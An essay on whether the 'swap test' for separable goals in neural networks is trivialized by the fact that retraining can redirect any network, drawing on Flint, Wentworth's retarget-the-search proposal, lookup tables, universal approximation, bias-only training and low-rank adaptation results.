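# Does retraining make every network's goal swappable? The trivialization objection to the swap test

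## What a separable goal is and how the swap test looks for one

The swap test is a proposed way to find out whether a system has a goal in roughly the sense that a taxi driver has a destination. A driver given a new address changes destination but keeps the same car and driving skills. The idea is that if someone can likewise change what a system pursues and leave everything else in it alone, the system holds its goal as a distinct part. According to the trivialization objection, the test is useless for neural networks because further training can make any network do something else, so every network would pass. Neither the test nor the objection seems to have an established statement under these names. The test is condensed from proposals that AI safety researchers have made since 2020, and the objection is reconstructed from a doubt that those proposals raise.

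A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. In a network that steers a mouse through a maze on a screen, for example, the picture of the maze goes in as numbers, the network multiplies and adds them layer by layer, and the output is a choice between up, down, left and right. Training runs the network on many mazes and adjusts the weights slightly each time so that the choices score better. A system's policy is the rule by which it picks an action from what it observes, and in a trained network the weights determine that rule. Fine-tuning, or retraining, is further training of an already trained network, which changes some or all of its weights.

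Suppose the mouse always heads for the top right corner, and someone fine-tunes the network until the mouse heads for the bottom left. That person has redirected the network, which means only that its behavior has changed, whatever happened inside. Retargeting is more demanding, because it means changing which goal the network pursues while leaving intact the machinery it uses to pursue goals. If the network works out routes from the layout of the walls and a stored target, changing the stored target would retarget it, and the mouse should then reach the new corner in mazes that weren't used in the retraining. If the network had instead learned many local habits about when to turn, the fine-tuning may just have replaced them with other habits. The two networks could have had exactly the same policy before the fine-tuning.

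Psychologists have long drawn a similar line between goals and habits. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that the best mark of goal-directed behaviour is that goals combine with knowledge of the world. A runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch without separate training. In the laboratory version, an experimenter moves the water in a maze to a new place. If a rat soon stops visiting the old place, that is evidence of a goal, while continuing to go there shows a habit. (Abel and Ho do not offer this as a necessary and sufficient condition.) The experimenter changes the world to see how behaviour responds, whereas the swap test changes the system and keeps the world fixed.

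A separable goal is held in a part of the system, called the goal slot, that someone can change without rebuilding the parts that work toward the goal. The simplest example is a memory register that contains a target location.

### Flint's robot, ball and tree

The closest thing the test has to an origin is Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020), which concerns physical systems in general. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any of a broad set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller target configuration set, even when something disturbs it along the way. One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It holds an estimate *x* and repeatedly moves it slightly downhill on the function (*x*² − 2)², which is zero exactly where *x*² = 2. If someone changes *x* to another positive number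 while the loop is running, the program still arrives at 1.414, whereas most code would not recover from such a change. A negative number is outside the basin for this target, and the loop then settles on the negative root.

Flint does not take the example further, but the same program has the property that matters for the swap test. Overwriting *x* changes the search's current position, while replacing the 2 in the formula for the slope with, say, a 3 changes its goal. The loop then settles on the square root of three, and it still recovers from interference with *x*.

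Flint calls this property retargetability. A system has it if a microscopic perturbation can turn it into a system that still optimizes but has a different target configuration set. In his conclusion, he also requires the altered system to be equally robust. After the change, a robot might carry its vase to the new spot across a clear floor but stop at the first closed door. It would still optimize to some extent, but less robustly than before, so it would meet the first definition but not the stricter one.

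In one of Flint's examples, a robot has the goal of moving a vase to a certain location. A few tiny changes to key memory registers give it a different location, and the system of robot and vase then tends towards a different end. He also imagines a robot that makes sure a ball reaches the bottom of a valley. Flipping the sign on some critical computations makes it work to put the ball at the highest point instead. Plenty of other microscopic changes would break the robot, so the changes that give it a new goal have to exist but don't have to be common.

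Without the robot, the ball in the valley is still an optimizing system by Flint's definition, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. But in general no microscopic change will make it roll somewhere else. That would require reshaping the valley, because nothing smaller than the valley represents where the ball ends up.

The tree falls in between. It grows towards its full size from a seed, a sapling or even a stump. To make it grow towards something else, such as leaves of a different shape, someone would have to change the genetic code in all of its cells at once. Each change would be tiny, but changing only one or a few copies would probably not affect the tree's growth. So the tree carries something like a written specification, but not in any one place. Flint adds that a tree, unlike the robot and its vase, does not divide into a part that optimizes and a part that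 is optimized.

Flint's definition does not by itself pick out things with goals, since even the ball counts as an optimizing system. According to a review beneath the essay, the definition misses an agent's ability to steer a whole class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. The definition also excludes some systems one might expect it to include, such as a feed-forward network that identifies faces. The question of retargeting such a network does not arise, because a system has to steer something towards a target before we can ask how easily that target can be changed.

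*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) tries to define retargetability exactly. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule, because a system and its surroundings can be written down completely there. A pattern of cells *p* is robust for an outcome *P* within a set of surroundings *C* if *p* brings *P* about in every member of *C*. The pattern is retargetable for a collection of possible outcomes if there is one set *C* such that, for each outcome *P* in the collection, a small change turns *p* into some *p*′ that is robust for *P* within *C*. Retargetability therefore comes in degrees, and a pattern has more of it when smaller changes can redirect it to more outcomes across a wider range of surroundings.

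Krakovna and Kumar's examples show how broad this criterion is. A glider gun, a pattern that fires a stream of small moving shapes, is retargetable among the four quadrants of the board because one can rotate it. A pattern that works as a computer is also retargetable, because a different number on its input tape produces a different answer. Yet few people would say that a calculator aims at its answers. They also didn't settle how to measure the size of a change. Rotating the glider gun is a small change if measured by the length of the shortest description of that change, even though it alters many cells.

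### Wentworth's search with the target as an input

An engineer put the registers in Flint's robot, but nobody puts a goal register into a trained network. Whether training would produce one anyway is an open question. A proposal by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth depends on training producing a goal register, or something close to one.

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, described a way of giving an AI system the goal that its makers intend, under the slogan "just retarget the search". He makes two assumptions. One is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that different learners in the same world arrive at the same concepts, so that the system ends up with an internal concept for whatever its makers want it to aim at (what the user intends, for example). The other is that training leaves the system with a general-purpose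 search process that will accept different targets. Given both, there are three steps:

1. Find the internal concept that corresponds to the intended target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it searches for what the concept picks out.

Wentworth grants that either assumption could fail. He also suspects that the first step would be more like writing the target in the system's internal language than picking a ready-made concept. The method doesn't determine which target is right.

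The second assumption is the one that matters for the swap test. In a follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a good plan for it. His usual example is route-finding with A*, a standard algorithm that accepts any start and end on a road map. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it finds routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, and uses a rule of thumb like straight-line distance to decide which of them to explore further, rather than listing and comparing whole routes. Changing the destination to Denver leaves the algorithm unchanged, because the destination is an input. Wentworth thinks such rules of thumb depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal, though commenters on the earlier post doubt that a competitive search could manage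 without rules made for one goal.

He expects this in trained networks because, he argues, training favours solutions that take few weights to write down, and a search that breaks a large problem into smaller ones can use a single routine for all of them if that routine accepts any target. The premise is contestable. Ivan Vendrov replied that training with the usual penalty on large weights favours small weights rather than short descriptions, though the post still made him think inner search was more likely than he had before.

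If Wentworth is right, the system changes the target of its own search many times during one job, so anyone who wants to swap the goal has to choose which targets to overwrite. Overwriting the target every time the routine runs would make everything go wrong, including the route to Sacramento. The answer from the discussion under the earlier post was to retarget only the outermost call, which sets the whole job, and let the search keep choosing its own subproblems.

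Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, expects that by default the first artificial minds will be messes of interconnected kludges in which no goal stands apart from the rest. He thinks building one with even a rough goal slot that stays stable would take a mastery of cognition that people are very unlikely to reach just by trying to make a mind that works, though he guesses that a full superintelligence would end up with a clean design. He clarified his view because he had long said that most of the difficulty of alignment lies in pointing a powerful system at anything at all, and some people took him to mean that a practical system would have a clean slot with the wrong goal in it.

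Soares also says that people may reasonably talk about the messy system as if it pursued an objective, at least most of the time, to the extent that it forces events into a narrow range of outcomes. A description in terms of goals can therefore fit a system that has no goal slot, which is why one would want a test that goes beyond the description.

### The bare test

In its barest form the test is this:

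> Definition 1 (the bare swap test). A system that pursues a goal *G* has a separable goal if some edit would make it pursue a different goal *G*′ while leaving the rest of the system unchanged.

An edit is any deliberate change to a network's weights, its standing input, or its internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an output. A person can make the edit by hand or through training. The definition no longer includes Flint's word "microscopic" or Wentworth's search process. The test requires only one edit that works.

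*G*′ counts as a different goal from *G* only if it ranks at least some outcomes differently. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, researchers usually represent a goal as a function that assigns rewards to experiences. Abel and Ho point out that these numbers have meaning only through the preferences they represent. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so an edit that did this would change the contents of the slot but not the goal.

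A thermostat with a dial easily passes the swap test. It turns the heater on when the room is colder than the dial setting and otherwise keeps it off. With the dial at 19 degrees, the room settles near 19 and returns there after someone has had a window open. With the dial at 22, the room settles near 22 and recovers in the same way. The dial is the goal slot, and the edit is a change to a standing input. "The rest of the system" is usually hard to list, but here it is the sensor, the switch and the heater, which nobody has altered.

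A heater on a timer has no goal to swap. Running it six hours a day may happen to keep the same room near 19 degrees through an ordinary January, and running it eight hours may bring the room to 22, so an owner can redirect the heater by changing the timer. But if a window is opened, the heater still runs for the same hours, because it was never pursuing a temperature.

Even a system with a very simple goal can pass the swap test, because Definition 1 concerns whether the goal is separate from the rest of the system. A thermostat, for example, has one reading and one response, and none of the knowledge that a runner's goal combines with.

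Opening a window distinguishes the timer from the thermostat, because the timer doesn't respond to the drop in temperature. It is harder to distinguish the thermostat from a box that looks the same outside but contains only a list of temperatures, each marked on or off: 17 and 18 are on, 19 and 20 are off, and so on. With the dial at 19, the thermostat has the same policy as the box, so no experiment with windows will tell them apart. But the thermostat contains a setting that represents 19 degrees, while in the box 19 is just where the entries change from on to off.

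People want the swap test to distinguish a system that holds a goal from one that merely behaves as if it did. Some accounts of goals don't need this distinction, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) disputes the assumption that there is a goal inside a network to find. But retargeting a system in Wentworth's way does depend on the distinction, because the method requires a place to write the new target. The thermostat has such a place, whereas making the box aim for 22 degrees would mean rewriting its entries for 19, 20 and 21. Definition 1 doesn't limit how many entries one edit may rewrite.

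## The objection set out premise by premise

Since Definition 1 doesn't limit what an edit may change, an objector can count the retraining of a whole network as one edit. The trivialization objection then runs as follows:

1. A network that pursues a goal has a separable goal if some edit makes it pursue a different goal and leaves the rest of it unchanged.
2. For any network and any other goal, some retraining makes the network behave as that goal requires.
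3. Retraining is an edit of the kind that the test allows.
4. So every network passes the swap test, and the test is trivial.

A criterion is trivial if everything in the class under test satisfies it, so that passing tells us nothing.

Premise 1 applies Definition 1 to networks. The words "leaves the rest of it unchanged" don't exclude retraining if "the rest" means whatever the edit didn't touch. Every edit then leaves the rest unchanged, even one that alters every weight. In that case, the rest is just the network's architecture (how many layers it has and how they connect).

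Premise 2 is a factual claim, and mathematical proofs about what retraining can reach are somewhat relevant to it. It has to mean any goal that the network's inputs and outputs allow it to serve, since retraining cannot make a network write a poem if its only outputs are four directions. It also assumes that someone can list those goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* finds a similar assumption behind attempts to detect goals from behaviour or from a network's internal states.

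The objection needs only part of premise 2, because Definition 1 requires just one new goal. If no fine-tuning could get the mouse to head for a particular square, premise 2 would be false as written, but the mouse network could still pass by switching to another square.

### What the objection would prove

If the argument works, passing the bare test is no evidence that a network has a separable goal. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the mouse network has a goal slot. Because networks pass whether or not they have a slot, she should still think 30 percent after seeing this one pass. The objection doesn't show that networks lack goals, or that none of them has a goal slot.

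Other proposed marks of agency have the same weakness. According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), every system with inputs and outputs has a good explanation in terms of goals. A rock might have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. The paper also quotes Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something. It concludes that whether something is an agent depends on commitments people make beforehand, such as a principle that rules out some goals as uninteresting.

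Someone who wants to keep the swap test can likewise add a condition to it. A limit on the size of the change would make premise 3 false for heavy retraining. A ban on new learning would make it false for any retraining that teaches the network something, however few weights change. Requiring that capabilities survive would tighten premise 1, because "the rest" would then include what the network could do before the edit. Requiring one fixed place to accept many different goals would also tighten it. None of these conditions affects premise 2, because its truth doesn't depend on what the test allows.

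### A lookup table

The simplest kind of policy is a lookup table, which lists one action for each state. Imagine a mouse on an open five-by-five grid. Its table has "right" for every square in the first four columns, "stay" for the top right corner, and "up" for the rest of the last column, so the mouse reaches the top right corner from anywhere. To send it to the bottom left corner instead, someone changes all 25 entries, writing "left" for the last four columns, "stay" for the bottom left corner, and "down" for the rest of the first column.

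If reaching a corner from anywhere counts as pursuing it, the table passes the bare test, but nothing in the table was a goal. The closest thing to one was the "stay" entry. But also writing "stay" for the central square would stop the mouse there only if it started on that square or to the left of it in the same row. From the other 22 squares, it would still end up in the top right. None of the old entries helps the mouse reach the new corner either. Only the procedure of looking up a square and following its entry carries over.

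Real programs contain such tables. The chess program Stockfish combines a search through possible moves with a table for endgames, the positions with few pieces left. A commenter under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* considers changing Stockfish's goal from winning to maximizing the number of pawns it ever has. The search could work with the new goal, but the endgame table would be useless, and someone would probably have to recompute all of it.

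### Behaving as a goal requires and pursuing it

Premise 1 is about what a network pursues, while premise 2 is about how it behaves after retraining. Let *N* be a network, *g* a goal other than its present one, *e* an edit, and *e*(*N*) the network after the edit. B(*N*, *g*) means *N* behaves as *g* requires, and P(*N*, *g*) means *N* pursues *g*.

- To pass the bare test, *N* needs: ∃*g* ∃*e* P(*e*(*N*), *g*). In words, there is some other goal and some edit such that the edited network pursues that goal.
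- Premise 2 supplies: ∀*N* ∀*g* ∃*e* B(*e*(*N*), *g*). In words, for every network and every other goal there is some edit, in this case a retraining, after which the network behaves as that goal requires.

Even if we grant premise 3, the conclusion follows only if B(*N*, *g*) implies P(*N*, *g*), meaning that anything that behaves as a goal requires also pursues that goal.

Many people would deny this. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) mentions the idea that goal-directed models should adapt well to settings unlike their training. The 25-entry table doesn't adapt. If someone puts a wall directly to the right of the mouse, the mouse will push against it forever, because the table's entries don't depend on walls.

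A bigger table would fix that. The grid has 40 places where a wall could separate two neighbouring squares, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible layouts, or about 1.1 trillion. A table with an entry for each of the 25 squares in each layout has about 27 trillion entries. There are five possible actions, so each entry takes three bits and the whole table takes about ten terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Someone could fill it in by running a route planner on every layout. The mouse would then get around walls exactly as well as the planner does, and no experiment with walls could distinguish the two.

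On some accounts, the big table pursues its corner as much as the planner does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes scoring a system against a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. The score depends on how well the system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it optimises that function, so two systems that behave identically get the same score. If that is all there is to having a goal, there is no gap between behaving as a goal requires and pursuing it. But then the swap test also loses its purpose, because it was meant to tell the two apart.

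Other people think that pursuit requires something further inside the system, and they can fairly call the objection invalid as it stands. But this does little to rescue the bare test, because the tester still has to decide after the edit whether the network is pursuing the new goal. If she goes by behaviour, a big enough lookup table will pass. If she looks inside for whatever pursuit requires, her verdict depends mostly on that inspection, which she could have done before the edit. The objector can then fall back on a slightly weaker conclusion, that every network passes as far as anyone relying on behaviour can tell.

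### An edit for every goal and one place for all goals

Suppose that behaviour is enough for pursuit after all. Retraining still shows less than one might think, because of the order in which "every" and "some" occur. Compare two claims about a network *N*:

- ∀*g* ∃*e* P(*e*(*N*), *g*). For every goal there is an edit that makes *N* pursue it.
- ∃*s* ∀*g* ∃*v* P(*N*[*s* := *v*], *g*). There is one place *s* such that every goal has a setting *v* there, and *N* pursues the goal when *s* has that setting and everything else stays the same.

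The claim about one place is that changing the same part of a network, such as a goal slot, can give it any goal. This implies the claim about edits, which is that for each goal, some edit would give the network that goal. The reverse doesn't follow, just as every room in a hotel can have a key without there being a master key. Retraining supports only the claim about edits, since each new goal might need changes to different weights.

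The grid shows how much the claims can differ. Suppose each goal is to come to rest on one particular square, whatever the starting square. A route planner can store its target as two numbers, the column and the row, and changing only those numbers can give it any of the 25 goals. In the 25-entry table, every entry has to be open to change. If the entry for the central square were fixed at "stay", a mouse that started there would never leave, and if it were fixed at a move, the mouse could never come to rest there. The same is true of every other square, so the place has to include all 25 entries.

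Nothing so far rules out calling the whole table one place, and if we do, the table satisfies the stronger claim too. Any network that can be retrained to pursue every goal also satisfies it if the place can be all of its weights, because the setting for each goal is then the complete set of retrained weights. So the order of the quantifiers matters only if *s* must be only part of the table or network. We need experiments to find out whether trained networks contain such a place. In *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, for example, steering an agent's activations didn't make it pursue other goals, while a method that edited its weights was more successful.

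### Adjusting a system and replacing it

The most direct reply to the objection is to deny premise 3 and say that retraining replaces a system instead of adjusting it. Turning a thermostat's dial from 19 to 22 adjusts the thermostat. Replacing a thermostat with one that only ever holds a room at 22 also brings the room to 22, but it shows nothing about the old thermostat, which may not have had a dial. On this view, fine-tuning the mouse network until it heads for the bottom left in effect installs a different network.

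That is a reasonable description of overwriting all 25 entries in the table, but it can't be true of all retraining. Suppose the mouse network stores its target as two numbers, and fine-tuning changes only those two. The resulting network has exactly the same weights as if someone had typed the new numbers in by hand, so it would be odd to call one change an adjustment and the other a replacement. Anyone who denies premise 3 therefore has to say which changes adjust a network and which replace it, regardless of whether training made them.

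The swap test becomes circular for networks if an adjustment is defined as an edit that changes only the goal and leaves alone the machinery that serves it. To apply that definition, a tester must already know whether the network has a goal separate from the machinery, which is what the test is supposed to determine. The definition works for a thermostat because anyone can see the dial.

Physical scale doesn't separate small adjustments from complete retraining either. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint counts changes to the memory cells that hold a robot's code as physically microscopic. Overwriting every weight in a network also changes only the contents of memory cells, so by that standard even complete retraining might be a small adjustment.

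Another premise is that a system remains recognisably the same thing after an adjustment, but a successful retargeting could fail that condition. A commenter asked Wentworth whether one could easily retarget an adult human's search, given a full understanding of the brain and the ability to edit it. Wentworth expected that one basically could, but that the result would be "something quite different from a human" because it would pursue its one target single-mindedly. In his view, ordinary people spend most of their time doing something other than searching for ways to reach a target.

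The distinction can hold without a sharp boundary. Turning a dial differs from fitting a new thermostat, even if many cases lie between them. But fine-tuning usually changes many weights by small amounts, which doesn't closely resemble either. A defender of the test who picks a threshold also needs a reason for it other than that it rules out the networks they wanted to exclude.

### Speaking French and being able to learn it

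The difference between having an ability and being able to acquire it may be a better basis for the denial. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguishes two grades of potentiality. Any human being is potentially a knower, because humans are the kind of creature that can learn. Someone who has learned grammar is potentially a knower in a stronger sense, because he can use his knowledge whenever he wishes if nothing external prevents him. The beginner needs instruction and has to change, while the grammarian only has to start using what he knows. Aristotle thinks it absurd to say that a builder is altered when he uses his skill.

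Philosophers still draw similar distinctions. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* describes the ability to speak French as something a person can call upon even when it is dormant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) imagines a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She can't serve right now, but she keeps what the entry calls the general ability to serve. Someone who has never played lacks that ability and couldn't serve even if given a racquet.

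Like the tennis player, a network with a goal slot can pursue a new target with the routines it already has. A network that has to acquire new habits for the new corner is more like someone who takes a French course. Her success at the end shows that she could learn French, which nobody doubted, but not that she could speak it at the start.

An old argument about innate knowledge depends on the same point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness* explains that nativists think our nature includes things like ideas or knowledge, while empiricists tend to think we get all of it from perception. An empiricist can agree that people are born able to learn geometry. But if that were enough to make geometry innate, every truth people learn would be innate too, and calling one innate would not distinguish it from the others.

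The comparison with a student who learns French supports only the claim that what a network does after retraining may not show what it had before. It doesn't show that retraining replaces the network, because the student is still the same person after learning French.

Lewis (1976), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, explains why it's easy to slide from one to the other. He argues that saying something can happen means that it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which facts. An ape can't speak Finnish, given its larynx and nervous system. Lewis can speak Finnish, given his larynx and nervous system, but he can't, given that he has never had the training. Both statements about him are true, and the mistake is to waver between them.

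Likewise, the mouse network may well be able to head for the bottom left given its architecture, but not given its present weights and inputs. Anyone running the swap test has to choose what to hold fixed. If they fix only the architecture, every network passes, provided that premise 2 is true. If they fix every weight, activation and standing input, no network passes, because turning even a real dial inside a network changes one of them. A principled choice would have to fall somewhere between these.

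It would also need a better justification than a list of facts someone has decided to hold fixed. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects that speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learned it, so Lewis's account gives the wrong answer even in his own example. Speaking Finnish is also compatible with Trump's being President, which is irrelevant to whether anyone can speak it. Garrett concludes that "not all compatibilities yield abilities". For the swap test, the facts held fixed must therefore bear on whether the network could pursue another goal.

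A common way of talking about capabilities in machine learning further blurs the line between having an ability and being able to learn it. Some researchers count a model as already capable of a task if it can do the task well after a little fine-tuning, compared with the training needed to learn the task from scratch. This is reasonable in some cases. A person who spoke French as a child may need only a few lessons to get it back, and it would be misleading to say that those lessons taught her French. But a quick student who speaks good Spanish might also need fewer lessons than most people, even though she never knew French.

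## Whether any network can be retrained to any behaviour

Premise 2 of the objection is that for any network and any other goal, some retraining makes the network behave as that goal requires. Taken literally, this is false, because some networks are too small. For example, suppose a mouse is in the middle of a corridor with two lamps on the wall. The cheese is at the right end if exactly one lamp is on, and otherwise at the left end. The mouse's network has a single layer, which multiplies the state of each lamp (1 for on, 0 for off) by a weight, adds the two products and a constant, and sends the mouse right if the total is positive and left if it is negative.

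Let T(*a*, *b*) be the total when the lamps are in states *a* and *b*. To find the cheese every time, the mouse needs T(1, 0) and T(0, 1) to be positive and T(0, 0) and T(1, 1) to be negative. But T(1, 0) + T(0, 1) always equals T(0, 0) + T(1, 1), since each sum contains both weights once and the constant twice. A positive number would have to equal a negative one, so no weights work. Adding two neurons between the lamps and the output would be enough to solve the problem.

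Premise 2 is also ambiguous. "Some retraining makes the network behave" could mean only that suitable weights exist, or that a training procedure would reach them. Most of the relevant mathematics is about whether such weights exist.

### One other goal is easy to find

The bare test requires only one new goal, which is very easy to supply. In any network that picks a direction by giving each one a score, adding a huge constant to the score for "left" makes the network pick "left" whatever it observes. On an open grid, the mouse then reaches the left edge from anywhere. If that behaviour counts as pursuing the left edge, the network passes the test.

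That goal is rather poor, but a better one takes little more work. Suppose the mouse network heads for the top right corner of a maze and gives each pixel of the picture its own weights into the first layer. Someone rotates the arrangement of these weights by 180 degrees, then swaps the output weights for left and right, and those for up and down. The edited network treats each maze as the old one treated the same maze rotated 180 degrees, with its moves rotated too. If the old network reached the top right in 95 percent of mazes, the new one reaches the bottom left in 95 percent, provided that each maze is as common as its rotated version. This works whether the network plans routes or follows habits, and the person editing it doesn't need to know which.

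An even cruder edit is to replace all the network's weights with those of another network that has the same architecture but was trained to go somewhere else. So if an edit may change every weight, whether suitable weights exist depends only on the architecture, not on what the network was like before.

### Universal approximation

An objector who wants more than one new goal will probably appeal to universal approximation. George Cybenko proved in 1989 that a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can approximate any continuous function on a cube as closely as one likes. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) sets out this version of the result. Cybenko assumed that each hidden neuron's activation function, which turns the neuron's total into its output, is S-shaped. Later proofs cover almost any activation function, including the ReLU, which outputs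 its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

The general statement concerns a continuous function *h* on a compact set *U*, which here means a closed and bounded region, such as all pictures whose pixels have a brightness between 0 and 1. For every *h* and every error ε > 0, there are a number of hidden neurons *n* and a setting θ of the network's weights and constants such that the output *y* satisfies

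‖*h*(*x*) − *y*ₙ(*x*, θ)‖ ≤ ε for every *x* in *U*.

A policy that jumps from "left" to "up" is not continuous, but the network only has to give the right action the highest score, and the scores can vary continuously. The big lookup table for the five-by-five grid has a finite number of entries (about 27 trillion), so some continuous function gives the right scores for all of them. A wide enough network could therefore reproduce the whole table.

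The theorem doesn't establish premise 2, though. It shows that for any continuous behaviour and any margin of error, some width is enough, but that width can depend on the behaviour and the margin. Premise 2 is about a network whose width is already fixed, and the theorem doesn't show that such a network can have every behaviour.

Some fixed-size networks escape this limit in theory. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (2026) traces them to Maiorov and Pinkus, who found a special activation function with which a fixed number of neurons can approximate every continuous function on a cube to any accuracy. Only the parameters change from one function to the next. But greater accuracy requires larger or more precise parameters, and the inventor of one such construction noted that computing the required weight is practically infeasible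 even for small problems.

Real computers store each weight with limited precision, which brings the limit back. A network with a million 32-bit weights has at most 2^(32 million) different settings, while the grid has 5^(27 trillion) possible tables, or roughly 2^(64 trillion). That network therefore can't represent nearly all of the tables, whatever its activation function, so it can't be retrained to every behaviour. It might well be able to represent the tables that send a mouse to a corner, which are much more regular than most because a short route-planning program can generate them.

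### Training only the biases

A network can reach a very different behaviour without most of it changing. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) fixes all the other weights at random values and lets only the hidden neurons' biases change. A neuron's bias is the constant that it adds to its weighted inputs. The paper proves that such a network can still approximate any continuous function on a compact set.

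Their theorem again promises a width. Given a function *h*, an error ε and a probability of failure δ, there is a width *m* such that a random network of that width has, with probability 1 − δ, a set of biases that brings it within ε of *h*. The idea of the proof is to find a good network hidden inside a much larger random one:

1. By ordinary universal approximation, some network of modest size, with all its parameters tuned, comes close to *h*.
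2. Draw a huge hidden layer at random. If it is large enough, it almost certainly contains neurons whose weights and biases nearly match those of the tuned network.
3. Leave the biases of these neurons alone, and make every other bias so negative that the neuron's total never rises above zero. A ReLU neuron then outputs nothing, so only the matching neurons affect the result.

In this proof, the biases only switch neurons off, and the network is made wide enough that some of its random neurons match the target network by chance. By the proof's formula, copying a network with one input, three hidden neurons and one output takes 8.34 trillion random neurons. One reason the number is so large is that the proof requires three neighbouring neurons to match all nine of the target's parameters at once, although three suitable neurons anywhere in the layer would do. Williams and colleagues say that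 theirs is an existence proof and that their bound is no guide to the width needed.

In their experiments, much smaller networks were enough. They took one random network with 32,000 hidden neurons and trained it on seven sets of small images, including handwritten digits, clothing and characters from several scripts. Each task had ten classes and its own biases, while the random weights stayed fixed. On most tasks the network did about as well as a fully trained one of the same size, and it was significantly worse only on a set of Japanese characters. The fully trained network had around 25 million adjustable parameters, while the random one had 32,000.

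Williams and colleagues also tested whether switching neurons off was enough. In a network of 10,000 neurons classifying handwritten digits, learned on-off switches reached 91.9 percent accuracy, compared with 93.4 percent for learned biases. The switches left about 4,500 neurons on. Selecting neurons therefore accounts for most of the accuracy here, much as in the proof, although learning biases selected a somewhat different set of neurons.

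At a fixed width, training only the biases works for some random networks and not others. Williams and colleagues tried this with recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into them at each step, to make them produce a repeating wave. Training failed when the random recurrent weights were too small. In one case the output followed the first peak of the wave and then went flat. Networks with the same number of trainable parameters, but with their weights trained too, were not sensitive to the initial size of the weights.

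A random network also has no skills to preserve. It can't recognise a digit or a shoe before the training and can afterwards, so training the biases produced the whole ability. In the earlier comparison, this is a French course for a complete beginner. This doesn't matter for premise 2, which concerns only how the network ends up behaving. But the result doesn't show that a network that can already find its way through mazes would keep that skill while its destination changed, and retraining can certainly make networks forget.

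### Low-rank changes to the weights

The most exact result about fine-tuning is in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zeng and Lee, 2023). Low-rank adaptation is a popular way to fine-tune large models. In a network where every layer has *D* neurons, the weights between two layers form a *D*-by-*D* matrix. Low-rank adaptation freezes this matrix and adds to it the product of a *D*-by-*R* matrix and an *R*-by-*D* matrix, where *R* is the rank of the change. This leaves 2*RD* numbers to train instead of *D*², which is far fewer when *R* is small.

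Zeng and Lee proved that low-rank changes can make a fully connected ReLU network compute exactly the same function as any smaller target network, under a mild assumption, if

*R* ≥ *D* × (depth of the target) / (depth of the model).

Suppose the model has width 64 and depth 8, and the target has width 64 and depth 2. Then the required rank is 64 × 2/8 = 16.

To see why 16 is enough, give each of the target's two layers four of the model's eight. Without activation functions, four layers in a row would amount to multiplying by a single matrix, the product of the four. A change of rank 16 to each of them can change the product by a matrix of rank up to 4 × 16 = 64, and a 64-by-64 matrix can't have a higher rank than that. So the product can become whatever the target's layer needs. The ReLUs are an obstacle, but the construction also changes the biases. It raises them in the first three layers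 of each group until every neuron's total is positive for all allowed inputs, where a ReLU passes its input through unchanged. The fourth layer keeps a working ReLU and does the job of the target's layer. (The inputs have to be bounded for this, or no bias would be high enough.)

The assumption is that the model's weight matrices, and certain matrices that come up during the construction, are non-singular, meaning that one can undo multiplication by them. Zeng and Lee showed that random weights satisfy this with probability 1. A model with a dead neuron, whose incoming weights are all zero, would violate it.

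This is an impressive theorem, but "low-rank" makes the change sound smaller than it is. In the example, the adapters contain 8 × 2 × 64 × 16 = 16,384 numbers, twice the target's 2 × 64² = 8,192 weights. Six of the eight layers also become effectively linear, so little of the model's original computation is likely to survive. The theorem allows a lower rank when the model is already close to the target, and useful fine-tuning often needs much less, but the general guarantee comes from more or less writing a new network into the old one.

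Zeng and Lee explicitly left out the question of whether training finds the adapters, but they did run experiments. In networks of width 16, with a target of depth 2 and a model of depth 4, the error fell almost to zero at rank 8, as the formula predicts. This held both for adapters built by hand from the proof and for adapters found by gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. At low ranks, gradient descent did better than the construction. They also proved a similar theorem for a simplified version of transformers, the type of network behind language models, where a rank of half the embedding size (the width of the model's internal representation) is enough to match a target of the same size.

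Which weights one may change can matter more than how many. Zeng and Lee also considered retraining every layer of a random network except the first. With probability 1, no such retraining makes the network exactly equal to a given target, even one with a single layer. The frozen first layer can give different inputs the same output, and the later layers then cannot produce different outputs for those inputs. In the model of width 64 and depth 8, retraining all 28,672 weights after the first layer is therefore not enough, while adapters of rank 8, which contain 8,192 numbers, would match a one-layer target if the biases may change too.

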